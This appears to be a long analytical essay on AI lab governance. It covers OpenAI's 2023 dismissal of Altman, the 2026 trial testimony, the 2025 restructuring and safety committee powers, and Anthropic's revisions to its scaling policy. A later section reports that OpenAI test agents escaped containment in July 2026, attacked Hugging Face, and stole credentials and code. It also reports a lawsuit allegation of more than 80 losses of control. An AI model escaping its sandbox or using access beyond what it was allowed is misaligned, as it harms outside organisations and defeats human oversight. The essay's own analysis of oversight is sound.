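About 97% of the staff signed the letter. OpenAI's value lay mostly in people who could build the next model, so the directors risked keeping legal control of an organization with almost no staff. Probably fewer employees admired Altman than signed. Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not support him, and once most of a team has signed, anyone who refuses stands out.

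Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that Microsoft offered jobs to every OpenAI employee. In testimony quoted in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*, Toner said the offer made the employees' threat to resign much more credible and "changed the calculus for us" on how best to pursue the mission.

When executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. A charity that exists to benefit humanity might lawfully choose to close rather than do harm. But once Microsoft was ready to hire the staff, they could continue much the same work at an ordinary company, where no nonprofit board could stop them. This explains why a board bound only to its mission would give way, since destroying OpenAI might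 not prevent whatever the directors were worried about.

Nadella testified that he made the offer to reassure Microsoft's customers and to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google, according to Courthouse News. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours and estimated that taking on the OpenAI team could cost nearly $25 billion. That is about $32 million for each of 770 employees, which suggests that Microsoft expected to replace a great deal of OpenAI stock.

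Employees' stock also gave them a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk, and it went ahead after he returned. The risk of losing their shares would normally have discouraged employees from resigning, but Microsoft's offer promised to reduce that loss. Nobody has shown how many signed the letter because of the sale. Sutskever, whose own stake was large, said under oath that he was not worried about losing it.

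The directors made their position harder by saying so little about why they had removed Altman. Employees who had lost a popular leader, and possibly a large payment, heard only that he had not been candid. They then read in an internal memo that malfeasance was not the cause. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, and described the episode as "amateur city". The directors may have kept quiet because most of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati. Publishing them would have exposed her as the source while she was running the company, and she soon began working for Altman's return.

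### What people have said under oath

Much of the evidence about the dismissal comes from a separate dispute, a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and now owns a competitor, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders. Several people who had taken part in the dismissal testified when the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

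Toner said there had been no single cause for Altman's removal. In her testimony, she described a pattern of behavior involving his "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley gave a similar account in her recorded deposition, describing repeated crises and real doubts about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also said she had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees after the dismissal to say there had been an "evil coup".

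Murati's account matters more than most because much of Sutskever's memo relied on it. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he had sometimes deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Her testimony is firsthand evidence for part of what Sutskever had passed on.

Sutskever had not checked the memo's allegations himself. He admitted in his deposition that he had not spoken to any of several executives the memo named as witnesses, and said the idea "didn't occur" to him. One allegation concerned internal safety review. Murati had told him that Altman misrepresented a senior colleague's opinion about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's review body for releases. Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through that review, or whether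 Altman had wanted it to. He said the experience had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge.

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board," according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. He attributed the dispute to misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust, and said he had returned at the board's invitation. Musk's lawyer pressed him on his conditions for returning, which the lawyer said included removing the old directors.

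Accounts also differ on how hard Altman fought his dismissal from the start. He has said that he was ready to accept it until others resisted. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation described him going home the same day and gathering advisers and lawyers to plan his return. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, thought this differed from Altman's account.

The other main account is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose results OpenAI summarized in March 2024. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and had described their reasons accurately in public. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. The firm also found that they had hurried the decision, without warning key people, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman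 a chance to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security, or the pace of development. Toner has said publicly that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. These accounts could both be true, because directors who did not think any particular model was dangerous could still have worried that they had no way to find out if one was.

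The summary deserves some caution because OpenAI published no full report, the firm's findings are not testimony, and the committee that supervised the review reported to a board formed as part of the deal to bring Altman back. When asked about Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two members of that board, Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

| Point | Sworn evidence | What remains disputed or unknown |
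|---|---|---|
| Altman misled colleagues | Murati, firsthand; Sutskever, mostly from Murati | Altman denies trying to deceive the board |
| Altman resisted the board's oversight | Toner and McCauley | Altman blames misunderstandings |
| GPT-4 Turbo skipped a required safety review | Sutskever, secondhand | He did not know whether it had |
| The directors rushed the dismissal | Sutskever | WilmerHale agrees, though not under oath |
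| Microsoft's offer strengthened the staff's threat | Toner | Nadella denies having demanded Altman's return |

The trial settled none of these points. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose because they never got past the first question on their form, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact, and she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the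 jury's finding, as quoted in The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Why legal authority was not enough

Perhaps the structure gave the directors authority over people who had no reason to accept it. If so, the outcome would have been the same even if the board had investigated patiently and explained its decision fully in public. The strongest evidence is the behavior of Murati and Sutskever, who already knew the board's reasons and would have learned little or nothing new from a better explanation. Murati had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing him "for a long time", according to 97.9 WEVE. Yet within two days she was working for his return. Sutskever had written the memo and voted for the dismissal, but he signed the letter on Monday. He called this a "Hail Mary" and said, "I felt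 that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," according to Observer.

However, the employees changed sides during a crisis that better preparation might have prevented. Their private messages from Friday night and Saturday would help show whether the board could still have won them over. If most had already decided to follow Altman before Microsoft made its offer and before the board's silence began to annoy them, little that the directors did afterwards could have changed the outcome. The public timeline is mixed evidence, because Brockman and a few researchers left within hours but the mass letter came only on Monday.

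There is still a strong case that the directors handled the removal badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board "inexperienced" in board matters. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, a surprising misjudgment for someone who worked with them every day. The directors had no permanent successor ready and had not won Microsoft's support beforehand.

The four directors who voted to remove Altman had a reason for secrecy. The board had six members, so Altman needed to win back only one of the four to produce a tie, and Sutskever feared he would. This explains why they didn't warn Altman, but not why they had so little to tell their own staff or Microsoft's chief executive on Saturday.

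Bad handling would be the better explanation if a proper briefing would have kept Microsoft and the senior executives neutral. Messages that Nadella and those executives sent in the first hours might show whether they wanted the board's reasons or just wanted Altman back. In his testimony, Nadella complained that he could not get specifics, but he also wanted to keep the team away from Google, and specifics would not have weakened that wish. The best comparison would be another developer whose board dismissed a popular chief executive after a careful inquiry, had a successor in place, and published its reasons.

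The reasons may also have been too weak to justify a dismissal. WilmerHale's conclusion is often read this way, but a board may properly dismiss a chief executive in many cases where it isn't obliged to. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said a nonprofit's board can dismiss a chief executive it finds is not advancing the mission. He added that no board could accept it if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and lied about whether it needed one, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed facts that nobody proved at trial.

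Sworn, firsthand accounts from the other people named in Sutskever's memo, or WilmerHale's interview notes, would show how strong the board's reasons for removing Altman were. They would not show that weak reasons caused the staff revolt, because most employees had never heard the reasons. Employees may well have taken the board's silence to mean that it had no good case, but they could not have distinguished this from a board that had an excellent case and kept it private. The new board's decision to keep Altman after reading the findings does not settle much either. Its members may have found the evidence thin, or they may have been deterred by what happened to the previous directors who acted on it.

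On the evidence so far, the directors lost mostly because they lacked support, and they lost so quickly and on such bad terms because they handled the removal poorly. A better prepared board might have held out for a few weeks and got more in return for giving way, such as a say in choosing its successors, but it would still have needed the researchers to stay. Altman's supporters had another employer to go to, so they could remove the board's check on him without losing much themselves, while the directors might have lost the whole company by keeping it.

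### The directors who took over

D'Angelo was the only old director to stay. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Summers, an economist and former Treasury secretary, joined him. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. Microsoft had no right to a board seat, yet its chief executive had helped choose the people who would oversee its investment. Toner said that OpenAI "technically" had a say in the choice.

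In March 2024 the board added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for employees, and created a committee on OpenAI's mission and strategy.

The new directors knew far more than their predecessors about running large organizations, which addressed one of the complaints about the 2023 board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Altman rejoined the board that month, and D'Angelo was the only one of its seven members who had voted to dismiss him.

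## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and its safety committee

In December 2024, about a year after its nonprofit board fired and reinstated Sam Altman, OpenAI announced a plan to end that board's control of the business. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, the company said that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and run charitable projects in health care, education and science.

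Under this plan, the nonprofit would have been a minority stockholder, unable to dismiss a chief executive or stop a release. The restructuring completed on October 28, 2025, was rather different because OpenAI first had to satisfy two state attorneys general.

### From the first plan to the final agreement

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that operates and holds assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She opened her review in October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI announced its restructuring plan, and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran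 his own investigation and negotiated with OpenAI at length.

In May 2025 OpenAI reversed the central part of the plan. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a letter that the nonprofit's directors had decided to keep control after "serious deliberation" and talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. Each side had reason to credit itself, but the officials could have gone to court, and OpenAI needed the restructuring to raise money. It accepted limits in order to get funding, much as England's kings did after 1688.

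That month, the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain objected that even if the nonprofit kept control, the new company's directors would have no overriding duty to the mission unless the company's charter created one. Before the deal closed, OpenAI promised that safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission." The final charter creates such a duty only for safety and security. On other matters, such as lobbying, the directors may weigh the mission against profit.

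### What the nonprofit gave up

The largest concession was giving up the profit cap. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the cap would have sent any return above 100 times an investor's stake to the nonprofit. If an early investor's $10 million had eventually earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would have received $2 billion of it, but now the investor would keep the full $3 billion.

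In return, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company's shares. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so a tenfold rise would bring its value to about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

It is hard to say whether this was a fair exchange. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI had not disclosed the warrant's full terms or the details of its current profit caps. The nonprofit had reportedly owned only about 2% of the old business, so it probably does better now if OpenAI is very successful, but probably worse if OpenAI makes the extreme profits that the caps were meant for.

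The coalition also worries that the warrant's 15-year limit gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, which could bias its decisions on releasing models. The old structure had a similar problem, since the nonprofit stood to collect most if profits became enormous, but it set no deadline. As a charity, the Foundation would spend the money on grants, so its directors can sincerely believe that a higher share price serves humanity.

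The nonprofit also lost its special authority over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could in principle have let its directors keep such a system off the market. It now has power over AGI only through its authority over safety decisions and its power to choose directors.

### Who can undo the safety commitments

The restructuring agreements consist of Delaware's statement of no objection and a memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with the nonprofit. Their safety commitments are largely the same. The table shows who could weaken each one and how the states could respond.

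| Protection | Who could weaken or end it | How the states could respond |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors through its OpenAI Class N shares | The Foundation's board, by giving up the shares or agreeing to a charter amendment | Object or sue during 21 days' notice |
| Directors may consider only the mission on safety and security | The company's directors and stockholders, with the Foundation's written approval | Sue over the broken commitment; their right to notice is unclear |
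| The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release | The Foundation's board, which sets the committee's authority | Object after advance notice, which has no fixed length |
| The Foundation must approve six kinds of change in writing | The Foundation's board, by approving them | Object or sue during 21 days' notice of the most serious ones |
| The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice | The Foundation and California's attorney general, together and in writing | Refuse to agree |

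The Foundation's board appears in almost every row of the table, so the commitments protect the mission well against investors but less well against the Foundation's directors.

#### The right to appoint directors

The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole power" to appoint the company's directors but only "the power" to remove them. As the coalition reads the company's charter, stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than one-third of the board in any twelve-month period.

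If votes follow ownership, the Foundation had 26% of the votes when the restructuring closed, and the other stockholders had 74%. Removing a director whom the Foundation supported would have required about 90% of the other stockholders' votes. Microsoft, which held about 27%, could have blocked any such attempt by siding with the Foundation. New investment weakens this protection by diluting the Foundation's stake. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that the stake may have fallen to 22.3% after OpenAI sold $122 billion of shares in March 2026, which would reduce the required share of the others' votes to about 86%.

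By September 2026 the company's board had nine members, so investors could remove at most three a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Investors could use this power to remove directors who kept insisting on expensive precautions, which might make the remaining directors wary of displeasing investors. A director removed this way could still serve on the Foundation's board, which includes the SSC.

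Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive seems to have become harder. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that David Schizer, Elon Musk's expert witness, found that dismissal now takes two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors. Shopifreaks is an e-commerce news site relaying a court filing, so this detail deserves some caution. If it is right, six of the eight would have to agree, whereas four of six directors were enough in November 2023.

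If a minority of the company's directors refused to dismiss the chief executive, the Foundation's board could vote to replace directors with people willing to do it, and the company's new board could then vote on the dismissal. But the chief executive sits on the Foundation's board and would probably hear of the first vote before the second took place.

#### The duty to consider only the mission

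An ordinary PBC's directors could decide that a safeguard was useful but too expensive. OpenAI's directors may not reason that way.

OpenAI has not published how it decides whether something is a safety issue. Releasing a dangerous model plainly is one, but if executives wanted to move computing power from monitoring test runs to serving customers, they could present this to the directors as a budget question. The directors would then be free to consider revenue.

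To remove the duty, the company would have to amend the part of its charter that contains the mission, which requires the Foundation's written approval. The states may not get advance notice. California is entitled to 21 days' notice of changes to the company's mission and of changes that reduce the rights attached to OpenAI's Class N shares, but the company could delete the duty without doing either. Bonta would still have a good argument in court, because OpenAI agreed in the memorandum that its charter would contain the duty.

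#### The power to halt a release

The SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, so it doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power.

The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The chair may attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and must receive the information its directors regularly get and anything else they get about safety. The other committee members may sit on both boards.

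Two unpublished OpenAI documents define the committee's authority in detail: a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024, and the contract behind its right to approve the company's safety decisions. The board could presumably replace the resolution with a weaker one. It must tell California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need his permission.

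#### Changes that need the Foundation's approval

The company must get the Foundation's written approval before it:

- amends its corporate governance guidelines;
- amends the part of its charter that states its mission;
- merges, sells itself or sells material assets;
- issues more OpenAI Class N shares;
- creates other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions;
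- changes its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Foundation's OpenAI Class N rights.

These rights would stop a hostile buyer, or a group of investors who wanted to rewrite the charter. They constrain the company's own directors much less, and most of those directors also sit on the Foundation's board. The coalition suggested in 2025 that if those people are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's rights mostly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. In February of that year, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against an unsolicited takeover bid from Musk.

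The company's first public share offering will test these rights. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that OpenAI filed paperwork for an offering in June 2026 but now plans to go public in 2027. The coalition has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the SSC's contract will survive the offering. The concern is plausible because Anthropic redesigned its share classes just before its offering.

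#### The 21 days' notice and the courts

The notice requirement covers a change of control or mission, a material cut in the Foundation's OpenAI Class N rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice counts as filed only if it contains all the material facts. California's attorney general can request more information and hire experts to review the proposal, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. A dispute over whether a notice was complete could therefore delay a deal well beyond three weeks.

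He cannot veto the change, so his leverage is the threat of a lawsuit. The parties agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would hear disputes, but they set no fine for breaking the agreement. The coalition quotes Jennings as saying in October 2025, "We are not shy to go into the courtroom."

The states can also act against directors who do nothing. The coalition argues that an attorney general could intervene if the SSC failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission. But it would be difficult to prove a commercial motive, and a court would probably hesitate to second-guess directors who had read the evidence and reached a defensible view.

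### The committee's record before July 2026

The best public evidence of what the SSC does comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on May 12, 2026. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", he said, according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. The committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

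This is sworn testimony that the power exists in practice and that management has obeyed it. It doesn't establish whether management would obey an order it strongly opposed. In the published extracts, Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. A company might readily wait a few days for a missing test result but fight an order to shelve its main product for six months. If management has never pushed back, that could mean it respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for things management didn't mind giving.

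The coalition reviewed OpenAI's compliance with the restructuring agreements in September 2026. Its authors are critics, who had called the restructuring "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". They nonetheless found no definite breach. Of the 20 commitments they assessed, they rated OpenAI as follows:

| Rating | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation's right to appoint directors; the SSC's power to require safety measures |
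| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's approval right; written approval of major changes |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the Foundation; independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and committees of independent directors |
| Not yet due | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; the annual report |

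In the largest group, the authors had to make presumptions. For example, they could not confirm that the contract behind the SSC's approval right was still in force, because OpenAI had published nothing about it. To find out whether the company had weakened the contract, an outsider would have to rely on the attorneys general, who receive copies of material amendments.

The coalition's most serious concern was that the people overseeing the company were too close to it and too few. It objected to the overlap between the two boards and to the commercial ties that six of the Foundation's ten directors had to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July 2026 run banks that are OpenAI customers. The Foundation had no chief executive. It had made its first full-time hires only that March,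 and the jobs it announced were in grantmaking and general operations.

In its account of the structure, OpenAI defends the shared boards by saying that it wanted the mission and commercial success to advance together and wished "to avoid fragmented governance". This defense has some merit, because directors who run the company learn things that a separate board might never hear, and OpenAI's last fight between a board and its managers nearly destroyed the company. But the Foundation's safety powers are only useful when it disagrees with the company, and directors who serve on both boards would then have to overrule themselves.

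The closest thing to a reply about staff is Taylor's testimony at the same trial, where he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This division of labor is sensible, since a charity with a handful of employees should not try to duplicate a large research department. But it is less convincing as an answer to the worry about oversight, because somebody still has to check the department's work. OpenAI does not appear to have answered the request to publish the SSC's contract.

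The Foundation has less excuse for a lack of staff than the review suggests. The company must give it, free of charge, the people, research and model access it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. If the SSC has no analysts of its own, the board has probably not asked for any.

The dual directors must also take annual training on the different duties they owe to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, so a company employee helps teach the directors when to rule against the company.

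### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, around 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, where they stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI's employees had made several safety decisions in the weeks before. They had let the evaluation continue in June despite suspicious activity. After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Nobody has said publicly whether the SSC knew about any of this. If it did not, it could not use its formal power over safety, the strongest at any leading developer, because nobody had told it what was happening. If it did, it may have thought the repair was enough, a judgment that would have been wrong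 but not necessarily negligent.

The attack also exposed a possible gap in the committee's powers. OpenAI had not released the models involved, so halting a release would not have prevented the attack. The committee oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", which covers testing, but its authority to require safety measures extends "up to and including" halting a release. That phrase may only give the most drastic example its drafters had in mind, in which case the committee can also stop a training run, or it may mean that halting a release is the most the committee can do. The unpublished 2024 resolution would presumably show which reading is correct.

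After the attack, OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee the company's investigation. It also stopped work several times over the following months:

- In August, it paused some training and evaluation of Astra, its next major model, because Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.
- In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.
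- At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

A safety committee exists to make decisions like these, but no public account appears to establish that the committee made them. Kolter's two formal requests came before his testimony in May, so they were not among these pauses. OpenAI's announcements attribute the decisions to the company, which could mean the chief executive, the SSC or both. Critics were loudly asking whether the committee did anything, so OpenAI had good reason to mention an order from it. The lack of any such mention is weak evidence that management made the decisions.

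If management did decide on the pauses, it deserves credit for them. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's claim that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic was selling heavily to the same business customers that autumn. But if management starts a pause, it can also end it without asking anyone. A dated request from the SSC, or minutes of the meeting at which it discussed Astra, would help show whether management or the SSC was responsible for the pauses.

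The timing of OpenAI's pause casts some doubt on the view that internal judgment was enough. The company paused its most capable models after agents had attacked another company. Earlier, when the warning signs were still inside OpenAI's own systems, the people responsible had decided to carry on.

### A second independent director

The attorneys general required OpenAI to have, by late October 2026, a second Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. On September 9, seven weeks before the deadline and two months after the Hugging Face attack, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC and attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

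Until 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His appointment partly answers a former employee's complaint at the trial that the directors who took over after 2023 lacked safety experience.

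Christiano is also unusually blunt for a new director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behavior they could verify and not to treat his joining as an endorsement. If a director who had written this resigned in protest, people would want to know why, so management has some reason to keep him satisfied.

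*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum and describes the timing as closer to public relations than to planning. The review points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. The other two cannot outvote them, but they can ask questions in meetings, and Kolter can insist on seeing the company's safety information.

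There is a small doubt about whether Christiano's appointment satisfies California. Bonta's memorandum requires that, within a year, "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had also written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to this role, which suggests someone already on the board in October 2025, but Christiano was new. Delaware asked only for two directors without seats on the company's board, and the Foundation now has them. Bonta would have little reason to object, since a newcomer who never served on the company's board is arguably more independent than a director who had just left it.

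### The missing annual report

OpenAI also promised "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress toward its mission. The coalition expected the first report soon after the restructuring's anniversary on October 28, 2026, and listed what it should contain, including when the SSC had used its powers and how the committee learned of safety incidents. No report seems to have appeared by early December.

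A late report is a minor fault by itself, and OpenAI could dispute when it was due because the memorandum sets no calendar date. But a decent report would answer most of the open questions about the SSC. The memorandum doesn't specify the report's contents, though, so OpenAI could comply with a promotional account of its grants and its products' benefits that omits the committee.

The committee's other source of information is the company's employees. In October, it received a letter from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly or work with outside safety organizations. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

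Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers replied that they had acted within the working norms of the time. Outsiders cannot judge who is right, and a company must be able to punish real leaks. For the SSC, though, the effect on other employees may matter more than the merits of the case, because a part-time committee that depends on executives for information especially needs employees who will contradict them.

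### California goes to court

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. On November 16, 2026, he sued the Foundation and the company. His office alleged that OpenAI had "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

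The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* covers much more than one weekend in July. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its containment was inadequate. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also repeats, almost word for word, the warning about loss of control that Christiano gave when he joined the Foundation's board, but attributes it to current and former employees.

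No court has ruled on these allegations. According to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told AFP that the company had acted thoroughly and openly to understand and correct its models' behavior. He added that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory faces. Anthropic's and Meta's models had broken into other organizations' systems that year, though the coalition considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

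Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could also have used against a company with no nonprofit parent and no memorandum. The memorandum left him free to use them, since both sides reserved their rights in other litigation. His choice is understandable, because to win on the memorandum he would probably have to show what the directors considered when they made safety decisions. Under the laws he chose, he can focus on what the company did and what it told the public.

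The suit also raises doubts about whether the memorandum has kept the state informed. Under the memorandum, senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet Bonta's office at least every quarter, and the company must give the office timely information about its operations. Yet his office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If that is accurate, a year of scheduled meetings had not given the state a clear view of the company's safety problems.

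Bonta is asking for civil penalties and an injunction. Penalties would make carelessness more expensive, but OpenAI could pay them and continue as before. An injunction could require particular safeguards during testing, which OpenAI could drop only with a judge's approval, not by a vote of the Foundation's directors.

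## Scaling policies that the developer can amend

A scaling policy is a developer's published set of rules linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will have in place. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic and OpenAI can change their policies without the agreement of any judge, stockholder or public official, so the revisions show what a developer does with a safety rule it is free to rewrite.

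### How the conditional rule works

Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments, which require stricter safeguards if a model's abilities pass a stated threshold. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to block dangerous requests more reliably and guard more closely against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Anthropic grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2.

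Anthropic committed that if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development and deployment until they were. Without this commitment, Anthropic could have missed its targets for safeguards without having to pause.

Safeguards for models several generations away are hard to specify. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, expecting to specify them later. OpenAI did much the same with the highest danger level in its framework. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company has to work out what its rule requires when it has the most to lose from a strict answer.

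Anthropic says the rule changed what it built. To meet ASL-3, it developed classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It activated the full standard in May 2025 and judged the cost reasonable.

### Who can change the rule

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the Board must approve them "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust). The trustees can object but have no vote. The clause doesn't require a supermajority or limit what the Board may change.

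Anthropic must publish a new version of its scaling policy on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences from the old one. It can therefore change the policy without advance notice, as it did with version 3.0, which it announced on the day it took effect. Employees and customers who had relied on the old text had no chance to argue for keeping it.

Anthropic's executives need the directors' approval to change its scaling policy. OpenAI's executives can amend the Preparedness Framework themselves, and their changes stand unless the directors intervene. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented OpenAI's last full rewrite as a finished document. OpenAI gave more warning in August 2026 by saying that another rewrite was under way, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

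Executives can also change what a policy requires without amending it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and also helps propose amendments and approves decisions to train or release models. This makes the policy easier to run, but it also means that management will usually decide how to interpret an ambiguous rule.

### Anthropic's revisions before 2026

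Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of its policy with version 2.0 in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy. Anthropic published some lapses that the review found. The company had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area were not designed to show whether the model was below the threshold by the required margin.

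Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems likely enough for a three-day delay. It responded partly by tracking compliance better and partly by relaxing the rules it had broken. It extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. It also replaced the fixed safety margin with a looser requirement to estimate how further development would affect the model.

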